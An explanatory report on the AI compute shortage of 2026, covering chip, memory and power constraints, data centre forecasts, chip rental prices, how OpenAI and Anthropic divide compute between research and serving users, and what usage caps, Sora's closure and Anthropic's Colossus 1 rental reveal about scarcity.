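Making more AI chips requires several companies to expand together. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips and joins them to their memory. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. All four companies need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

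Chip factories take years to build, and many manufacturers had underestimated demand. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded in May that chip production had become a limit on how fast companies could add computing power. Output can still rise quickly when a new design is ready. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Broadcom shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

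The chips also need electricity, about 1,000 watts each. By the end of 2025, AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State at peak demand. Epoch AI finds that leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, so the power supply has to grow about 2.4-fold a year for computing power to grow 3.4-fold.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), who work at SemiAnalysis, are among the most optimistic forecasters of data centre construction. In *Datacenters 2027*, they counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October and forecast about 50 gigawatts of additions in 2027, twice what the investor Brad Gerstner had guessed. In response to his guess, they listed 40 campuses, totalling over 24 gigawatts, that are in an advanced stage and due in 2027. Most of these are more than half finished, and they are a small share of the several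 hundred such sites that SemiAnalysis's three forecasters track.

Even an extra 50 gigawatts would be too little for 3.4-fold growth. Starting from roughly 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, power capacity would have to grow by about 100 gigawatts in 2027 alone. An extra 50 gigawatts is consistent with computing power growing about 2.6-fold, the rate measured over the past year. The supply of tokens could grow faster than that if new chips serve more tokens per watt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also think the shortage could move from buildings to chips, and some new sites would then have to wait for hardware.

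Long construction times add to the risk of ordering capacity before demand is known. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and lenders expect to still be paying out money for its chips in the summer of 2027. If demand grew tenfold a year, it would grow more than fortyfold in those 20 months. A company that planned for that growth but saw demand grow only fivefold a year would have about three times the capacity it needed.

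The price of a contract depends heavily on who carries that risk. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared yearly prices for a megawatt of AI computing capacity. Customers pay about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year on five-year contracts. Building that megawatt costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so some of the long contracts barely cover it. At the short-term price, a builder would earn back its construction costs in little more than a year, before running expenses, but only if it kept finding customers.

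That gap is easier to explain if buyers expect the shortage to ease. If they expected it to last five years, they would bid up five-year contracts until the two prices were closer. But some of the long contracts may be older, and sellers would charge extra for flexibility in any market. In April, some buyers were still paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later, according to the data company Silicon Data (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

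Money has been less of an obstacle than chips and buildings. In August, Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's programme, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted Anthropic's long-term lease payments as the main source of repayment, and Google and Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses if those payments stopped. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' computing power.

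This case covers one very fast-growing company, and the financing depended on guarantees from suppliers that profit when Anthropic uses more chips. Lenders provided $4.5 billion without a guarantee, but they charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, partly because they would also be repaid last. The guarantors also have limited money. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or borrow more to keep building at the same pace.

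### What chip rents show

Chip rents rose in the first half of 2026, as expected if demand was growing faster than supply. The rent for an H100 rose by around 30%, according to The Economist. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which tracks one-year contracts, found a 40% increase by the spring. It attributed the increase to Anthropic's coding tools, the popularity of open-weight models, and newly funded AI companies that all wanted chips at once.

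Advertised rates show the same trend over a longer period. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted prices from 75 providers. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for still older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The newest group's increase overstates the change in price, because the group includes both a consumer graphics card and Nvidia's B300, and the mix of listings changes from month to month. The middle group's modest rise is more informative, because chips that old would be expected to get cheaper.

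By late November, the supply of chips exceeded demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that appeared suddenly over the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, by nearly 30% and that Anthropic returned some chips. He argues that new US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia may also release some capacity.

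If demand were growing three times as fast as supply, chip rents would have to keep rising steeply to hold use down to what the chips can deliver. A rise of 30% or 40% followed by a few weeks of falling rents looks more like a temporary shortage that eased as supply grew or growth in demand slowed. The fall could still be a pause, and it may reflect cancelled research projects more than weaker demand from users.

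Token prices are a poorer guide to scarcity. Epoch AI predicted in May that a shortage would make tokens from large models more expensive, but average token prices fell while chip rents rose over the year as a whole. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers that sell below cost to win customers can keep token prices low while chips are scarce, and the average price is weak evidence of what tokens from the largest models cost. Demand in late 2026 therefore partly reflected low prices that providers may not be able to afford for long.

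### Why a shortage might not last

The number of chips needed to meet demand for tokens depends on how much computing each token takes. If that amount fell 2.9-fold a year for the work people want done, it would offset the gap between tenfold growth in demand and 3.4-fold growth in supply. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain little of that drop, since computation per dollar improves by only about a third each year. Most of the drop must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

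Kimi K2.6 shows how fast smaller models catch up. It scored close to OpenAI's August 2025 model, GPT-5, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's best model in May, GPT-5.5, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. A business whose work GPT-5 could already do had little reason to pay for a more capable model.

Some businesses seem to have drawn that conclusion. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which handles business spending, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model now gets a lot of work done. Their token use kept growing. Ramp's data covers only its own customers, who may not be typical. Lower spending also partly reflects the price war, so the saving in chip time is probably smaller than the saving in dollars.

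The forecasts of shortage assume that users won't settle for last year's performance. They hold the size of the model fixed at about a trillion parameters, so a token in 2028 takes as much computing as one in 2026. The efficiency figures instead hold performance fixed, and leave out the harder work that people take on once better models make it possible. In 2026, companies moved routine work to cheap models, but Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, largely because of demand for expensive models. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to leave agents running longer. Computing needs will fall only if efficiency improves faster than use grows, and token counts can't show whether it does because they don't record which models produced the tokens.

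Flat fees may also exaggerate demand. A subscriber pays nothing for an extra token until reaching the cap, and Apple's engineers are spending their employer's money. Epoch AI notes that the big providers have mostly kept subscription prices the same while adding more expensive tiers, such as the $200 version of ChatGPT. If providers charged for every token, some of this use would disappear, though nobody has published how much. The figures for Apple and Meta are especially likely to overstate demand because both companies were encouraging heavy use.

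Finally, companies may have ordered too many chips. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to offload servers they had committed to rent. If close to 50 gigawatts of new data centres are added in 2027, that year alone could add more capacity than all AI data centres had at the end of 2025. Many of those sites are too far along to cancel cheaply.

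The evidence for a glut is still thin, consisting mainly of brokers' accounts and a few weeks of prices. A startup's spare servers may also lack the memory and fast links that agents need, and they don't help users of Claude or ChatGPT unless Anthropic or OpenAI rents them. The developers that serve the most demanding customers have been expanding faster than the market as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 and that Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At those rates, the two companies can relieve their own shortages for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, even if the total supply grows no faster than before.

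## How AI companies divide compute between research and serving users

When OpenAI or Anthropic gets a larger share of the world's chips, its customers benefit only from the chips used to serve them. In 2025 that portion was about half at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. Neither company regularly publishes a breakdown, so these figures come from investor documents, press reports and the filings companies make before selling shares.

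### What is known of the split

The earliest usable figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI took them from press reports on documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion on R&D compute overall, or 74% of its compute spending. Counting research at $1 billion instead gives 69%. Figures for the last quarter were projections, but the numbers are plausible because OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion would leave a margin of roughly 50% after inference.

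In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the company's cloud bill grew from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion in a year. Spending on inference therefore rose about 4.5-fold, while spending on R&D rose only about 1.6-fold.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
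|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic row is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI based it on a press report of a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, and treated the other 60% of revenue as inference compute. The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they went public. They had few customers at the time, which explains why so little of it went to inference.

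Heim's figure of about 60% for R&D matches Anthropic's share in 2025 and is somewhat higher than OpenAI's. But the two companies account differently for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use when they sell access to the developers' models from their own data centres. Anthropic pays for this compute, so its inference figure includes it. OpenAI's figure excludes the compute Microsoft used, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Epoch AI thinks that compute could add up to 25% to OpenAI's fleet. If it added the full 25%, all of it for inference, R&D would fall from 50% of OpenAI's total to 40%.

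### How little goes to final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. To calculate each run's cost, they divided the number of operations it needed by the number a chip achieves in an hour, then multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. They compared the cost with R&D spending one quarter earlier, because companies pay for the work before they release the model.

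MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because those companies can copy what already works and skip experiments. They could not tell whether this was true from three companies with such wide ranges.

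In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, or 7% of all its compute spending. It spent nearly four times as much on inference. So it was already spending more on serving users than on training in the narrow sense that governments' compute thresholds use, but still far less than on research as a whole.

A final training run can still tie up many chips while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to nearly 400,000 over that year, so the run may have occupied between a fifth and a half of it. Pausing such a run to serve users during a few hours of high demand would idle a large, tightly linked cluster. Experiments are smaller and more numerous, and are probably easier to postpone.

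### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

The best recent evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed on October 26. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion. The prospectus divides that expense, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of it went to R&D and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers.

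A third of $8.9 billion is about $3 billion, so serving cost Anthropic at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents based on the 2025 figures. Part of that drop may be because one set of figures comes from a press report and the other from a prospectus. The rest could be because serving became cheaper or customers moved to models with higher margins. Either way, Anthropic's revenue grew greatly while the share of its compute that served customers seems to have shrunk.

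Dollar figures are a poor substitute for token counts here. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticize Anthropic for not disclosing its token volumes, its cost per token, or how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. They want regulators to require these figures, much as oil producers must report barrels and the average production cost per barrel.

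Total compute spending is easier to follow. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, calculates that Anthropic earned about 40 cents per dollar spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The investment research firm Sacra, in its profile *Anthropic*, reports that the figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Compute spending had risen 77% in three months, to $9.9 billion, and just over half of that was the expensive short-term capacity described earlier. Because these ratios include spending on research, they can fall when a company trains more, even if the cost of serving each customer hasn't risen.

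Anthropic treats both too little and too much capacity as risks. It told investors that developing and deploying its models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", for which it competes with some of the world's richest companies. It usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which has to pay for the planes whether or not it fills the seats.

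Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, who have made no comparable commitment, can leave at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come and $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. A company in that position has good reason to order somewhat less capacity than it hopes to need, and to ration capacity or pay short-term prices if demand turns out high.

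### Why the totals for its commitments differ

Press reports of Anthropic's future compute commitments range from $417 billion to $895 billion, mostly because the totals include different things.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Compute and infrastructure agreements starting in 2026 and 2027 |
| $542–567 billion | The same, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
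| About $800 billion | Apparently the same, plus SpaceX and Anthropic Direct |
| $895.4 billion | The total in the amended prospectus of November 2 |

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) uses the first total, and Forlini uses the second. Forlini separately lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's chips and $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, a programme under which partners build and run data centres for Anthropic. Adding both to these totals gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which matches the "roughly $800b" that Mowshowitz took from the original filing. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the items don't overlap.

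The November total also includes short-term commitments and deals that Anthropic signed after September 30, which probably explains the remaining gap. About $213.8 billion of the $895 billion total is conditional or can be cancelled, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The other $680 billion or so is firm. About half of the total falls before 2031, and the rest stretches to 2045.

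Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, the most relevant figure for customers who want more usage in 2027. That is about 1.8 times the $39 billion it would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. Capacity should grow faster than spending, because chips keep improving and five-year contracts cost less than half as much per megawatt as short-term ones. However, the timing of payments doesn't match the timing of chip deliveries, and Anthropic will decide later how much of the new capacity goes to research.

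### Why spending on the two might be similar

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect a roughly even split between the two. It began with the coincidence that a year of serving OpenAI's users took about as much compute as training one model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

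A developer can reach the same quality in two ways. It can train a small model for longer, so that each answer takes little compute, or train less and use more compute on each answer, for instance by having the model write out its reasoning or by generating many attempts and keeping the best. Epoch AI concluded in an earlier review of such techniques that each could typically cut one kind of compute, training or inference, by a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

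Suppose that using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference to a tenth. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each and serve the same users at the same quality. Its total would fall from 101 units to 20. A trade of this kind saves compute as long as either training or inference uses much more than the other, and the savings stop when the two are equal.

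The exchange rate need not be even. Say that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, a shift of size x changes the total to

total = T × 10^(βx) + I × 10^(−αx)

If T and I already minimize the total, no small shift can reduce it, so the slope at x = 0 must be zero. That requires βT = αI, and therefore

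training's share of compute = α ÷ (α + β)

If using ten times as much compute for training cuts the compute needed for inference a hundredfold, training should get two thirds of the total. For one side to deserve ten times as much compute as the other, a tenfold increase on the larger side would have to cut the smaller side by ten orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI saw no evidence of tradeoffs that extreme.

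Developers can spend more compute on training to reduce the compute needed to serve a model, but only until the techniques for doing so run out. Even after a developer has shrunk its model as far as it can, serving a billion people may take far more compute than training did. Epoch AI also notes that developers can't foresee demand and that memory bandwidth may limit inference more than training. Retraining a model to use less compute takes months, so it can't relieve a sudden shortage.

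It is also unclear what to count as training. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, nearly four times the cost of its final training runs but little more than a third of what it spent on R&D. Its even split in 2025 fits the theory only if experiments count as training. They arguably should, because they also make later models better or cheaper to run, but their results carry over between models, which the formula doesn't account for.

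Growth also raises the share of compute that goes to research, because a company does research this year for the users it will have next year. OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D spending in 2024 was almost three times its inference spending that year, but only about 60% of its inference spending in 2025. A fast-growing developer can therefore devote most of its current compute to research and still use roughly equal amounts for research and inference over the life of each model.

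### Is the shortage a choice?

A company that uses half its compute for research could serve more users right away by doing less research. Anthropic could raise its serving capacity by half if it moved about 15% of its compute from R&D to serving users. It has software that assigns work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so the obstacle is unlikely to be purely technical. On this view, customers hit caps because the company prefers to use the capacity for something else.

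The argument for spending compute on research is that it keeps the product worth buying. According to Sacra, many companies pay for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases change which is better. Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown suggests that weaker models can quickly hurt a developer. Research also reduces the compute needed to serve users, so a developer that stopped it would soon need more chips than its rivals to do the same work.

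Giving up research would relieve a shortage of serving capacity only temporarily. OpenAI could have doubled its serving capacity at the end of 2025 by moving all its research compute to serving users. But if demand grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's compute fourfold, demand would have caught up after about nine months, and OpenAI would have had no new model to sell.

The reply is a convincing argument against ending research, but a much weaker one against trimming it. A developer that moved 10% of its compute to customers would fall behind slowly, if at all. Much of the value of research to a company lies in staying ahead of competitors. If all of them cut back together, customers would get more capacity and no company would lose its place, although better models would arrive later. The chips to serve more customers exist, but competition makes it hard for any one company to move them away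 from research.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how highly it values research. In the first half of 2026, it earned more than $5 for each dollar it spent on serving. If extra serving compute had earned a similar return, moving chips from research to serving would have been very profitable in the short run. Either Anthropic expected research to be worth even more, or extra capacity would have earned much less than the average. Lower earnings from extra capacity are likely for subscribers, who brought in 21% of revenue over the first nine months and pay the same when a usage cap rises, but less likely for customers who pay by the token.

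### Research that runs itself

The split could move further towards research. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the leading developer automating its own research. The group's forecasters expect compute to shift towards experiments and running AI researchers inside the company, leaving a smaller share for customers. An hour of chip time that speeds up the next model may be worth more to the developer than what a customer would pay for it.

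According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. OpenAI's researchers increasingly use coding agents, which is an early form of the same thing. All of this work is technically inference, so the world could run far more inference while outside users get less of it.

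The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell from about three quarters in 2024 to a half in 2025. Anthropic's research share seems to have risen in 2026, so the two companies don't show a common trend. Developers also need revenue from customers to pay for chips, which limits how much compute they can shift to research, though less than it might seem. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would cover more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate without any revenue, and it is nearly twice the payments Anthropic has committed to make over the next 12 months.

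### The developers' share of the world's compute

Even the largest developers use a modest part of the world's AI chips. The table below shows Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column divides each figure by 16 million, Epoch AI's estimate of the chips that were installed and running.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
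| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five had about 38%. Epoch AI concluded in May that they probably had less than half, but that conclusion depends on how long new chips take to install. The estimate of 16 million assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If they took two quarters, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had almost exactly half.

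The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies use the same chips for many other things. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and serves Gemini to companies. Outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that about half of Meta's capacity went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

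If OpenAI used half of its fleet for inference and Anthropic used 40%, together they served customers with the equivalent of about 1.35 million H100s, or only 8% of the AI compute running in the world. This excludes the chips Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models.

Developers can also rent chips to each other. In 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI and had more chips than its customers needed, rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, which had too few chips to meet demand. The data centre's capacity, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, was around half of what SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025, and it increased Anthropic's total by a quarter.

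Epoch AI illustrates how long such gains could last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they could add capacity only about as fast as the industry makes chips. To expand serving any faster, they would have to use compute more efficiently or take it from their own research.

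## Reading usage caps, product closures and restricted releases as evidence

A developer that cannot add chips quickly has to choose which requests to serve. Companies announce the resulting usage caps but rarely publish how busy their chips are. But a cap alone is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because a company with plenty of chips might also limit use, for example to make its heaviest users pay more or to keep a dangerous model away from attackers.

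### Why flat-rate plans need limits

Developers sell access to their models in two main ways. Businesses that build software on a model usually pay per token through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. Most individual customers pay a flat monthly fee for use up to a cap.

An agent can cost more to serve than a flat subscription fee brings in. OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool, can run an agent around the clock, and The Next Web (2026) puts the cost of one such agent at $1,000 to $5,000 a day at API prices. Subscribers could run it on a Claude plan that cost $200 a month. API prices include a large profit margin, and Anthropic's serving costs can have averaged at most 18 cents per dollar charged in the first half of 2026. At that rate, one day of running the agent would still cost the company $180 to $900.

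The cost of an extra request also depends on whether the chips are busy. A developer that has rented chips for a year pays for them even when they are idle, so serving one more request at night costs little more than the electricity. For an H100, electricity comes to about 10 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with rent of $2.74 an hour. At midday, when every chip is busy, the same request displaces someone else's. A company with enough chips for its busiest hours would therefore have little reason to treat those hours differently. In the long run, heavy use is expensive at any hour because the company has to order more chips.

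Companies could raise prices until demand fell to what they can serve. Heim told Scientific American that he expects them to do this eventually, but that for now they prefer usage limits so that everyone gets to try the product.

Most paid Claude plans have one usage cap that resets every five hours and another that resets every week, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. The five-hour cap stops people from using a week's allowance in one burst, and the weekly cap limits their total use. Other methods save compute without turning anyone away. ChatGPT's Auto mode sends easy questions to models that answer quickly. Anthropic made Sonnet, a smaller model, the default for its users, and in early 2026 it lowered a default setting that controls how Claude thinks. Users may not notice these changes and often lose nothing, since a question about the weather doesn't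 need the best model.

When developers bill by the token, customers decide which requests are worth making. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), ServiceNow and Uber had used up their AI token budgets for the whole year by May 2026. Developers can also close a product, or release a new model to a few customers first.

### What different motives predict

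Each reason for a limit suggests who should be affected and what should bring the limit to an end.

| Reason for the limit | Who should be affected | What should ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | All kinds of customers, mostly at busy hours | New chips or lower demand |
| Charging heavy users more | Flat-rate subscribers, at any hour | A higher payment, or competition from a rival |
| Stopping abuse | Accounts that break the rules | Better ways to detect abuse |
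| Safety | Certain users or requests, whatever they pay | Better safeguards, or time for others to prepare |

These reasons often overlap. A company that is short of chips has more reason to charge heavy users, and someone who resells access also uses capacity. Poor forecasting isn't in the table because it explains why a company ran short, not whether it did. It is a likely cause when one developer is turning customers away while its rivals still have spare capacity.

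### Limits before 2026

OpenAI paused new subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, its $20 plan, in November 2023. Sam Altman said a surge in use had exceeded the company's capacity, and sign-ups reopened about a month later. This is good evidence of a shortage, since a company that only wanted more money from heavy users would not turn away new customers.

Two similar episodes followed in early 2025. In February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers on its $200 plan and to API customers. Altman wrote that the company had run out of chips and would add tens of thousands the following week, and Plus subscribers began getting the model around then. In March, a new image generator was so popular that OpenAI temporarily limited its use and delayed it for free users, who got it within days. In all three cases OpenAI blamed capacity and the restriction was brief, as one would expect if chips were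 the problem.

Anthropic's motive for its weekly caps was less clear. It announced them in July 2025, to start on August 28, and estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that some people ran Claude Code continuously and that one had used "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic's email to customers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, also blamed account sharing and reselling, and said that all of this affected capacity for everyone. Anthropic set a separate weekly cap for Opus 4, its largest model at the time, which suggests that it was worried about the cost of computing as well as rule-breaking. But weekly caps are still in place more than a year later, so they seem to be a lasting part of its pricing rather than a response to a temporary shortage.

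Microsoft, like Amazon, reported a shortage of its own. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in October 2025 that she expected demand to exceed the company's capacity until at least the middle of 2026.

### Spring 2026: peak hours, Sora and OpenClaw

To move customers away from busy hours, Anthropic first doubled usage limits at other times. The offer ran from March 13 to 28 and excluded 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, when people are at work in both Europe and the eastern United States. Before the offer ended, the company also tightened limits during those hours. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), an Anthropic employee said on X that free, Pro and Max users would use up their five-hour allowance faster at peak times. About 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, but only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan, Max 20x. Some heavy users reported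 using up their five-hour allowance in 20 minutes.

Anthropic changed when people could use their allowance but left the weekly limits the same. This makes sense if it had too few chips at midday and spare ones at night. If it had only wanted heavy users to pay more, it could have lowered the weekly limits.

Anthropic was partly responsible for the shortage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that nothing could protect a company that bought too much compute, and Axios reports that he signalled he would rather lose some customers temporarily than take that risk. OpenAI, which had bought more compute, responded to Anthropic's peak-hour caps by saying it would double its own usage limits.

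OpenAI had less spare capacity than that offer suggests. On March 24 it announced that it would close Sora, its app for generating videos. A spokesperson told Engadget that the decision was linked to growing demand for compute, as reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more explicit in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said the company's two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that "we are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things".

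Brockman also gave as a reason the difficulty of developing both Sora's models and OpenAI's GPT models, which are built differently. OpenAI kept its image generator, which is popular and runs on GPT technology. Demand for Sora had also weakened, with downloads down 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). However, closing Sora meant losing a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion, so OpenAI must have had strong reasons. A shortage of chips made it harder to justify keeping a product with falling demand, but OpenAI might have closed Sora even without the shortage.

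OpenAI shut Sora down in stages, which doesn't suggest an emergency. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the end of the app and September 24 as the end of the API, so businesses had another five months of access. Customers with unused credits could spend them on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In early April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate allowance for OpenClaw and similar tools. They could still connect these tools to Claude, but had to pay for the tokens they used. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API. Subscribers got a credit worth one month's fee and could ask for a full refund, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*.

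OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, offered another explanation, saying that Anthropic had copied popular features of his software into its own product and then shut out the open-source competition. He had by then joined OpenAI, which gave him an interest in the dispute, but his suspicion was reasonable because the rule depended on whose software sent the request, not on how many tokens the request used.

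Cherny's contributions to OpenClaw support Anthropic's account. His changes helped it make better use of cached text, and a tool that caches poorly could take up several times as much capacity as Claude Code for the same work. Someone trying to destroy a competitor would be unlikely to help fix that problem, though Anthropic could still have welcomed the advantage for its own product.

### Did limits ease when Colossus 1 arrived?

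On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. It expected to get more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, drawing over 300 megawatts. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans, stopped lowering Claude Code's limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and considerably raised the API limits for its Opus models. Amodei said the deal was meant to raise limits for subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

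The higher API limits are especially informative because API customers pay for every token, so flat fees cannot explain why Anthropic had kept those limits lower. Some API limits would exist even with plenty of chips, because they also protect a service from sudden surges, but a company with chips to spare would not need a new data centre before raising them.

Anthropic then raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% starting May 13, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. On June 5, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Cowork, its agent for office work.

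Increases of this size are plausible. Colossus 1 added about 25% to the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If 40% of that earlier fleet served customers, using all of Colossus 1 for serving would have raised serving capacity by about 63%. The true gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic's fleet had grown by May and some of the new chips may have gone to research. Usage limits can also rise faster than capacity, since few subscribers use their full allowance.

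The timing fits less well, because Anthropic raised the limits on the day it announced the deal, when many of the chips were probably not yet in use. Anthropic also credited other recent compute deals, so some capacity may already have arrived. Or Anthropic may have used some research chips to serve customers for a few weeks, knowing that more were coming.

Competition could also have pushed Anthropic to raise its limits. OpenAI was courting Anthropic's customers, and in mid-May it offered new business customers two months of Codex for free. But if Anthropic had had idle chips, it could have raised limits at almost no cost. Instead it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second SpaceX site, according to Epoch AI. Competition may have made Anthropic willing to pay that much, but the deal suggests that it also lacked the spare chips to raise limits.

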